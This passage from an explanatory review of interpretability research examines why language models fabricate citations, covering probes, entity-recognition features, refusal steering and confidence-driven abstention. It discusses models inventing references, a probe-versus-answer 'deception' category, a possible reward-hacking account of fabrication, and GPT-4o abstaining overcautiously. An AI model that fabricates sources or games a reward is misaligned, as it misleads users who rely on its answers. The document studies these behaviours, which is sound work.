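*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) may explain the remaining signal. The paper reports experiments on 12 models that blocked information from the key words of the question and tracked how a probe's verdicts changed. It argues that the signal has two sources. One depends on information flowing from the question to the answer, much like the recall process that Cheang and colleagues describe, and the other comes from the generated answer itself. The second source could help when a model recalls something real but irrelevant, because the model's activations might still mark the finished answer as wrong.

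Some fabricated references, such as the invented operations-research textbook that GPT-4 kept crediting to Hillier and Lieberman, probably resemble associated errors. Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that probes would have the most trouble with references like this, which are also the most likely to convince a reader. But they tested only short factual completions, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Naboulsi reports separate results for fabricated references based on real works.

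### What the labels contribute

In all these experiments, researchers chose a property and trained the probe on examples labeled for it. Those labels determine how the probe combines thousands of activations into one prediction. The model itself may never combine them that way, and the researchers could equally have trained a probe to detect the language of the title or the length of the author list.

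One way round this is to search for a truth signal without labels. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should if the probe tracks truth. But many other properties satisfy the same rule, and without labels nothing directs the probe to truth instead. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B, accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and the probes had mostly learned to tell which sentence contained the negation.

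If invented and remembered references produced the same activations apart from random variation, a probe could not reach an AUROC of 0.89 on new questions, however its training data were labelled. The activations therefore differ in a systematic way that a simple formula can pick up. Some of that difference probably reflects missing knowledge, and an unknown part reflects the wording and subject of the references.

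Detecting a fabricated reference from a model's activations doesn't establish that the model itself concludes the reference is fabricated. Obeso and colleagues built a system that stopped Llama 3.3 70B and replaced its answer with "I don't know" whenever a probe's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more often correct, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers. The decision to abstain came from the probe and the threshold. To abstain unaided, a model would need its own mechanism connecting what it recognises with whether it answers.

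## Which internal features decide whether a model answers or declines?

Several models have at least part of a mechanism that links what they recognise to whether they answer. Some of their features respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. Researchers can change these features to make a model decline a question it would have answered, or answer one it would have declined. In one of Anthropic's models, researchers have also traced how such features contributed to a fabricated citation.

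### Splitting activations into features

A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore can't find a concept such as "unfamiliar name" by checking neurons one at a time. Many use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. For the activations x of one token at one layer, it learns the approximation

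x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is the direction of one feature, a fixed list of numbers as long as x. Each a measures how active that feature is on this token, and b is a constant. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions of x and every a that isn't zero. As a result, only a few features are active on each token, and many of them respond to something people can identify.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns features without labels. Researchers work out what each feature means afterwards by looking at the text that activates it.

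The directions can also be used to steer the model. Adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations (x + αd) while the model runs strengthens that feature, and subtracting it weakens the feature. If the output changes as expected, that is evidence that the feature affects the model's behavior, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

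In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They studied the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, using the sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*.

Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They classed an entity as known to a model if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. The unknown entities in this dataset were therefore real, although the researchers also used invented names as illustrations.

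Each feature's separation score is the difference between how often it was active on known entities and on unknown ones. A feature that was active on 70% of unknown films and 10% of known ones would score 0.6 as a detector of unknown films. To find general features rather than ones that only worked for films, the researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was the highest, once for known entities and once for unknown ones. The best features were in the middle layers.

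In the smaller Gemma model, the known-entity feature activates on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature activates on "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

As a further check, the researchers used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often each feature was active on these titles and includes results from repeating the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B.

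| Model | Unknown-entity feature | Known-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The differences were in the expected direction, but in the Gemma models the unknown-entity feature was inactive on almost half of the new songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, for example because an older song has the same name.

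The features might simply respond to unlikely tokens, since unfamiliar names tend to consist of them. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activity on ordinary web text with the probability the model had given each token. The correlations were below 0.07 for all three models, so unlikely tokens alone don't explain the features' activity.

### Steering refusals

Ferrando and colleagues then tested the post-trained version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Without steering, the model declined some of the questions. When they raised the unknown-entity feature, it declined nearly all of them, for all four types. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly.

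They also edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is arguably better evidence than the near-100% refusal rate, because that rate came from very strong steering, about twice the size of the activations.

For example, the model declined to say when an invented player called Wilson Brown was born. When the researchers raised the known-entity feature, it replied that Brown was a baseball player born on 1 August 1994. The model correctly answered that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but it declined to answer when the researchers raised the unknown-entity feature.

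The feature seems to control refusals only within a certain range of steering strengths. The model originally gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player it didn't recognize. It declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400, but at 800 to 1,000 it wrote about a soccer player called Leo Barnhart.

Google DeepMind trained these autoencoders on the base models, which had not been trained to decline questions. The features still controlled refusals in the post-trained model, so Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training reused an existing mechanism. Pretraining might well produce such a feature, because text is more predictable after a famous name than after an obscure one. Post-training would then only need to connect the feature to declining.

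The features also affect recall. Models contain *attention heads*, components that move information from one token to another. Two heads in Gemma 2 2B attend to a name and extract facts about it. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of them promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of Leonard's teams. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even when the name was known, and raising the known-entity feature increased it.

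The evidence was less consistent across all later heads. The researchers compared each model's top unknown-entity feature with ten random features. The top feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of the random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity feature reduced attention more than the random features in nine of ten tests.

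Effects on refusals were also weaker in the two larger models, and raising Llama's known-entity feature didn't reduce refusals at all.

The model's reports about its own knowledge were harder to change. When asked "Are you sure you know" a particular player or film, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering shifted these answers in the expected direction, but the known-entity feature had only a slight effect. A feature can therefore strongly influence whether a model declines but have much less effect on whether it reports not knowing something.

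### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained 30 million features to stand in for part of the model's computation. For any prompt, they could then draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how features raise or lower one another's activation and the probability of each output.

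Because the stand-in model is imperfect, the researchers tested the graphs' predictions by changing features in Claude itself. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

One of the prompts was about Michael Batkin, a name that Claude doesn't recognise. When the researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". Guessing a sport is reasonable when predicting text, since the next word is almost certainly the name of one. When they used the chat format to ask which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

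The attribution graph for the apology shows several influences:

- Features that are active in any conversation between a human and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. Claude therefore starts out inclined to decline.
- The words of the name activate "unknown name" features, which make the "can't answer" features more active still. A general feature for first names contributes too, so Claude seems to treat names as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise.
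- Features related to sport push Claude towards naming one, but the push towards an apology is stronger.

When the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by raising and lowering the "known answer" features. When they raised them on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, though according to Anthropic it chose chess quite consistently. When they lowered them on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

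If Claude declines by default, it needs some sign of knowledge before it will answer. A false sign can then lead it to invent an answer, even if the features for declining work normally.

### A citation traced to a familiar name

The same features explain a citation error. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write. The paper is real, but the citation counts as fabricated because it has the wrong author.

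They also asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of their co-authors. This time Claude apologised and said it couldn't confidently name one. The "can't answer" features promoted this response, with support from two features for unknown names. None of the "known answer" features were active.

When Claude named the wrong Karpathy paper, Lindsey and colleagues found that several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and were suppressing the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially lowered the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and Claude eventually declined. They did not find that the "can't answer" features were highly active, as they were for Batson, and overridden by another part of the model.

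So the features for declining still worked, but Karpathy's familiar name had suppressed them. Recognising a person is only a rough guide to whether a model can recall a particular fact about them, and here that false signal of knowledge caused the error. Claude did connect Karpathy with deep learning, and once it had begun to answer, that knowledge helped it produce a plausible guess.

The table summarises the interventions on all four prompts.

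| Question about | Unchanged answer | Change to features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Declines | Raise "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan | Basketball | Lower "known answer" | Sometimes expresses uncertainty |
| Michael Jordan | Basketball | Raise "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| Josh Batson | Declines | Raise "known answer" | Invents an answer |
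| Andrej Karpathy | Names the wrong paper | Lower "known answer" | Eventually declines |

The evidence concerns a particular group of features and the decision to answer, so it doesn't rule out a signal of doubt elsewhere in Claude. Claude chose the title several words later. It may have been uncertain between several titles then, and a probe on its activations at that point might have detected an error. The evidence also comes from a single answer by a single model, so it can't show how many fabricated citations arise in the same way.

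Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that looks more like an ignored signal of doubt. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732. It also responded to text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The researchers had excluded refusals, so the results cover only questions the model answered, including some it got wrong while the feature was active. But they didn't steer the feature to see whether it affects the answers, so the model may not use it at all.

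False signals of knowledge may be especially common when people ask for references on a topic. A request for five papers on RFM analysis mentions a familiar topic and contains no unfamiliar name that could activate the "unknown name" features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics, like familiar people, can suppress the "can't answer" features. If so, a model could begin its list without any internal sign that it remembers only two suitable papers. This is an extrapolation, because they traced a request about an author, not a topic.

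### Familiarity is not knowledge

Lindsey and colleagues point out several weaknesses in their account. To get interesting effects, they had to change the features much more than the features normally vary. Raising the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question didn't make Claude decline, although the circuit suggests that it might. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

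They also doubt that the features reflect a deeper awareness of what Claude knows. Claude may be guessing what it is likely to know from the names in the question. The guess is usually good, because a model that has read a lot about somebody can usually answer questions about them, but the Karpathy example shows how it can fail.

An experiment by Isaac Kauvar in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) partly supports this doubt. Kauvar told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model said it didn't know. Without that instruction, it answered correctly. The attribution graph showed that playing a child made "I don't know" features more active, even though the model could answer the question.

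Another feature in the graph responded to the problem's difficulty and was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschooler answered. Claude's "I don't know" features therefore seem to depend partly on what a character would be expected to know. The experiment is preliminary and based on a single attribution graph. But if the assistant is also a character that Claude plays, as Kauvar assumes, its tendency to decline may partly reflect what an assistant would be expected to know.

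*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how far familiarity and knowledge can diverge in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study asked them about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A probe on the models' activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 for every model. Famous names were also easy to separate from obscure real ones, so the signal doesn't depend on invented names looking odd.

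For the 42 famous athletes, Brzezinka also sampled five answers per model and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade them by two standards. The strict standard required all five answers to be completely correct, and some answers failed it only because they were cut off. The softer standard allowed omissions but not invented achievements.

| Model size | Famous athletes answered correctly, strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|
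| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model recognised famous athletes about as well as the largest, but could rarely describe them reliably. If recognition alone determined whether it answered, it would answer most questions about famous athletes and often get them wrong. Semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers to the same question, was better at finding these errors. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.87 at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes, but was worse than the activations at separating famous names from invented ones.

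Models can also treat a name as familiar when they have never encountered the person. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific individual for 14% to 20% of made-up names. False familiarity therefore remains fairly common in models much newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper tested the models' answers rather than their internal features, so it doesn't show that the same mechanism is responsible.

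### Do other models decline by default?

The known-entity and unknown-entity features seem to be more general than Claude's default of declining. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post describing an informal study of the model's base version, found no such default. The model's most likely answer to the unfinished sentence about Michael Batkin was golf. Claude also named a sport when the researchers left out the chat format. Both results are consistent with the idea that post-training creates the default.

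In the same study, the researcher took 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin and activated them on the Batkin prompt. At twice their normal strength, basketball became the most likely answer, and its probability rose from 3.4% to 12.5%. But some of these features probably represent basketball itself, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. Removing the same features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of basketball by about 30 percentage points, but removing an equal number of random features lowered it by about as much, which suggests the drop came from general disruption.

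Post-training doesn't always make a model decline by default, either. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B, a post-trained model. It declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. It answered all 296 questions about earlier events, and 156 of those answers were wrong.

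Nearly every question about recent events mentioned a year, so Kazei concludes that Qwen was responding to the date rather than to its own uncertainty. But the date can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen answered many of the recent questions. Among the questions it declined or got wrong, a probe on its activations predicted refusals 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier based on the question alone. For Gemma 2 2B, the difference was 16.3 points.

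Kazei also looked in Qwen for a feature that specifically represents confabulation and found none. Wrong answers seemed to come from the model's ordinary attempt to answer when the relevant fact was missing. Qwen seems to attempt an answer by default unless something triggers a refusal, whereas in Claude the attempt to answer has to overcome a tendency to decline.

Steering Qwen also showed that a model can start to decline and then answer anyway. A strong enough push in one direction made all of Qwen's wrong answers begin with the opening of a refusal, but only about a third became full refusals. Kazei got the same rate by making the model start with those words, without changing its activations. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply opens rather than what the model can recall.

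A model can begin a refusal without completing it, so it is important to check what it writes after its first few words. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, such as a statement that the model cannot access real-time information. In Kazei's tests on the same Gemma model, Gemma completed 87% of the refusals it began under strong steering, but only 30% to 40% under weaker steering. Ferrando and colleagues used strong steering, so most of the refusals they counted were probably genuine.

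A feature that makes a model decline may also have little to do with knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals based on missing knowledge with refusals based on safety. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number, a request for a real person's private number, and a harmless version of each. For each kind of refusal, they calculated the average difference in activations between prompts that models should decline and the matching harmless ones.

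In six versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the two differences pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals was also 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. The reason for refusing became more distinct in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse comes before the specific reason for it.

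Much of the activity that leads to "I don't know" may therefore be general refusal activity. If steering a feature makes a model decline, that doesn't by itself show that the feature represents missing knowledge. The evidence is stronger for Ferrando and colleagues' features, because the researchers first selected them for their response to unfamiliar names and then found that these features affected refusals.

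A model's activations can also differ between familiar and unfamiliar names even when the model almost never declines to answer. Brzezinka's four Polish models gave 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. Two were refusals, both from the largest model, and one was hedged. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, and the models may have had little training in declining. But even the smallest model's activations distinguished famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, and it answered every question about both.

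## Why does a model answer when its own signals point to doubt?

Three explanations are plausible for why a model answers questions about names that its activations mark as unfamiliar. The signal of doubt may be missing or wrong for a particular answer. It may be present but have little effect on what the model writes. Or it may have some effect, but less than the model's tendency to supply what the user asked for. More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

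### When the signal is missing or wrong

Sometimes a model's internal signals give no useful warning of an error. In the Karpathy case, Claude's features indicated knowledge that it didn't have. The errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to learned associations pose a similar problem, because inside the model they look much like correct recall.

Models can also have low certainty when their answers are correct. Simhi and colleagues found many such cases, even on questions the models could answer reliably. A model that declined to answer whenever its certainty was low would not give those correct answers and would still make its confident errors.

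In Naboulsi's study of Tülu 3 8B, a probe ranked a fabricated citation above a real one 89% of the time, so a lack of internal signals can't explain most of the fabricated citations.

### When probes and answers disagree

Some researchers compare a model that answers wrongly despite an accurate internal signal to a person who lies. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined how often the comparison fits. They tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on questions with two possible answers. For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model gave the answers with the verdict of a linear probe on its last layer. In one example, a model gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, but the probe favoured "no". (Sting is a singer whose band was called The Police.)

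Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements into three types:

- **Confabulation:** the model is confident in a wrong answer, but the probe is unsure. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the word.
- **"Deception":** the model is confident in a wrong answer, and the probe is confident in the right one. The researchers took the label from earlier work and don't claim that these models intended to deceive.
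- **Heterogeneity:** the model and the probe are each better on different questions.

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-J's own answers, the probe, and a weighted average of the two.

| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True or false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

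Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. "Deception" was common only for the true-or-false claims, where the probe also made many errors and GPT-J's own answers were no better than guessing. The researchers used one prompt wording per test and think better wording might have changed that result substantially.

The probe also had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples and the model did not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question-and-answer pairs, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets. So a gap between a probe's answers and a model's can arise because the model hasn't learned to use information it has.

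Both models are tiny by current standards, but the distinction still matters for citations. An uncertain probe output for a reference indicates doubt, which is different from a strong internal signal that the work doesn't exist.

### The doubt a model expresses

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared how uncertain models sound with how much their answers vary. They define *verbal uncertainty* as

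VU = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where P is a claim, U the words a model uses and C the context. Pr(P | U, C) is the probability that a listener would give the claim after hearing those words. If someone asks for England's 29th largest city, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has a higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". In practice, another language model scored the answers. For the variation between answers, the researchers used semantic entropy.

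The doubt the models expressed in words was only moderately related to their semantic entropy. Across three sets of short factual questions, the correlation averaged about 0.3 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B. Part of the mismatch comes from how semantic entropy treats refusals. A model that refuses every time expresses a lot of doubt but has low semantic entropy, because its answers all mean the same thing. But many wrong answers were worded confidently despite high semantic entropy. The models nearly always either refused or stated an answer as fact, instead of hedging.

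Ji and colleagues then found a direction in the activations that controls how uncertain a model sounds. They computed it by subtracting the average activations for questions with confident answers from those for questions with uncertain answers. Adding this direction made the models sound less certain, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. When they detected a likely hallucination, they added the direction in proportion to the gap between semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty. The table shows the average percentages of all answers before and after steering.

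| Model | Confident errors | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, with a small loss of correct answers. Some of the drop in errors came from disruption alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, random directions produced about two-fifths of the reduction.

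These models could express doubt, but often didn't when their answers were unstable. The steering system linked expressed doubt to instability using semantic entropy, which software calculated from repeated answers. When probes instead estimated both kinds of uncertainty from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, confident errors fell only to 26.8%, little better than the 28.0% with random directions. So the experiment is better evidence that the link was weak than that the model's own activations could easily supply it.

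### Signals that detect but don't control

The signal that identifies invented names may not control whether a model refuses to answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, using the post-trained version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly. But when the researchers strengthened the signal by steering the model along the difference between the groups' average activations, the model refused less often and fabricated more.

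Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between a direction that detects invented names and one that promotes refusals. The cosine similarity was only 0.12 and was almost the same in the base model, so they infer that the gap originates in pretraining. That inference is weak because they calculated both directions from the weights that turn activations into words, using lists of typical opening words. The result may show only that post-training barely changed those weights. They also found that the angle doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

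Ferrando and colleagues made a model decline nearly every question by raising its unknown-entity feature. Galeone and colleagues raised a similar feature in the same model to as much as 50 times its normal strength, and refusals didn't change. These results seem to conflict, but the layer may explain the difference. The feature Galeone and colleagues raised was in layer 22 of 26, perhaps too late to affect the decision, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found their best features in the middle layers. A model may therefore have several signals of unfamiliarity, only some of which influence whether it answers.

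Other attempts to use detection signals to control a model's answers have mostly failed. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), changing the neurons that best revealed medical hallucinations affected answers about as much as changing random neurons. None of 16 comparisons between targeted steering and controls showed a statistically significant difference. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along probe directions corrected none of the errors, across several model designs and sizes.

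These results have limited relevance to fabricated citations, because an invented paper has no correct details to restore. For citations, it is more useful to ask whether internal doubt can make a model decline to answer.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a small positive result from a pilot. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along a hallucination direction steadily raised or lowered its score on a factual test, depending on which way it was steered. Steering along ten random directions had no consistent effect. The paper also found a stronger signal in the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B than in the base version, so post-training did not erase the signal in that model.

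### Does confidence cause abstention?

The best evidence that models do use their confidence comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave several models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured a model's confidence as the calibrated probability of the option it chose. They asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining, and told the models it was better to be safe than sorry.

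OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The researchers modelled its decisions as

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

where σ turns the total into a probability, as in a linear probe, and difficulty comes from how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs. Confidence from the first round was by far the best predictor. A rise of 10 percentage points lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

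To test whether a model's internal confidence affects how often it abstains, Kumaran and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 3 27B using the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. They calculated this difference only from questions the model had answered correctly. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

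This shows that activity before the answer can control abstention, but it is less clear whether that activity represents confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the best option and that of abstaining, so the steering direction may partly represent a readiness to abstain. The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifting confidence towards the real options, because that measure includes the probability of abstaining, which largely determines whether the model abstains.

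In another test, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first round still predicted its choices. But it was overcautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

The link between internal doubt and abstention depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Gemma almost never abstained at thresholds below 80% until the researchers tried 20 versions of the instruction and used the most effective one. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions when abstaining was optional, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

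Acting on confidence also helps only to the extent that confidence predicts whether the answer is correct. GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. In Gemma, a probe on the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

These experiments also made abstaining unusually easy by listing it as an option. A user who asks for five papers offers no such option, and the request implies that five suitable papers exist.

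### What happens when a prompt asks for citations

Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests give no credit for "I don't know", so models that guess score better. If training also rewards answers that appear well sourced, it could encourage models to invent sources. Naboulsi looked for signs of this using 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation.

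Twelve *checkpoints*, or saved versions of models, answered every question. They came from the Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B model families. Each family had a base model and versions from three successive stages of post-training. The first version came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The second came from preference optimisation, in which it learns to produce the kind of answer evaluators prefer. The third was the final release.

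Each checkpoint received every question in four forms:

- the question alone
- with a request for at least two academic citations
- with an instruction to admit uncertainty about a source rather than guess
- with a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, without mentioning sources.

Naboulsi counted how many of the 43,200 answers contained at least one fabricated citation. In post-trained models, asking for citations raised the estimated rate from 34% to 74%. In base models, it lowered the rate from 9% to 1%, mostly because they stopped citing anything.

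Length alone does not explain the increase, although longer answers have more room for citations. When post-trained models were asked for a long answer with no mention of sources, the rate was 45%, about 28 percentage points lower than when the prompt asked for citations.

The direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact percentages. Naboulsi had planned to accept citations that databases identified as real, but a hand-check found that 8 of 20 were fabricated. An AI judge then rechecked the citations that could change the results. Without this correction, the post-trained rate with a citation request is 57% instead of 74%, and the difference from the long-answer prompt is 13 points instead of 28. When the judge called a citation fabricated, it was right about 80% of the time.

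Fabrication also rose sharply with post-training. More than half of the increase in each family came with supervised fine-tuning, before preference optimisation, and the final stage added almost nothing. This suggests that preference optimisation is not the main cause. The models may have learned from example answers that a good answer cites sources.

Naboulsi's main prediction about training also failed. Naboulsi expected that if rewards encourage fabrication, the fabrication rate would rise fastest for obscure real works, where the incentive to invent a source should be strongest. It didn't rise significantly faster for them than for well-known works. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Naboulsi then added three more, which raised the chance to 83%, and the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

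The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the added checkpoints, fabricated more often when asked for citations (71.7%) than when given the question alone (47.8%). The other three base models fabricated less when asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why this one differed. Its pretraining text may have included many examples of instructions and answers, but the study didn't test this. The effect was still larger in post-trained models.

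Naboulsi concludes that fabricated citations may be a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. But Naboulsi concedes that instruction-following could explain the same results. A post-trained model may try to provide citations because the user asked for them, and invent some because it can't check them. The long-answer prompt doesn't rule this out. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training.

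In both explanations, the model is under pressure to supply what was asked for, either from a reward for appearing well sourced or from a general tendency to follow requests.

### Citing more often or less accurately?

Chen and colleagues found little difference between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-30B. When asked for 15 references, the base model got 2.3% of them entirely right and the post-trained model got 3.1%. The base model was slightly better on authors and slightly worse on titles and DOIs.

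Chen and colleagues and Naboulsi measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues required every model to fill in a fixed form for each reference, then measured how accurate the references were. Naboulsi measured how many answers contained a fabricated citation, and counted answers without citations as free of fabrication.

For a closer comparison, the last column of this table gives the share of answers with any citation that had a fabricated one, calculated from Naboulsi's published figures across all four prompts.

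| Model | Answers with any citation | Answers with a fabricated citation | Share of citing answers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, base | 21% | 9% | 44% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 80% | 53% | 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B, base | 19% | 9% | 48% |
| Tülu 3 70B, final | 84% | 41% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 5% | 3% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 13B, final | 76% | 49% | 63% |

In two of the three families, the base and final models were about equally likely to include a fabrication when they cited something. Post-training mainly made the models cite much more often, which fits Chen and colleagues' result. Tülu 3 8B got worse by this measure, perhaps partly because its final version gave more citations per answer that cited anything, and so had more chances to include a fabricated one.

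The comparison is rough because the base models may have cited mainly when they recognised the subject. Still, much of what post-training changed seems to be the decision to offer a citation at all, which is where a signal of doubt would be most useful.

### The effect of permission to abstain

Models can make that decision differently when instructed to admit uncertainty. The instruction reduced the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. The table shows the share of answers with a fabricated citation, for base and post-trained models combined.

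| Questions about | Question alone | Told to admit uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16% | 11% |
| Obscure real works | 29% | 8% |
| Works that don't exist | 55% | 14% |

With the instruction, fabrication fell by about 30% for well-known works and by more than 70% for the others. If the instruction had simply made models cite less, fabrication should have fallen by a similar proportion in each row. The difference suggests that the models held back more when they lacked the knowledge to answer. They may have responded to something like doubt, or to simpler cues such as an unfamiliar title in the question. The effect also varied widely between checkpoints, and Naboulsi doesn't report how many correct citations were lost for each type of question.

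The results fit the idea that models have a usable signal of doubt but give it little weight unless prompted to. They don't establish this, because Naboulsi didn't compare the internal signal under different prompts. If asking for citations increased fabrication but left the signal equally strong, that would be good evidence that the request outweighs the doubt. If the signal weakened, the request might instead be changing the model's assessment of its own knowledge.

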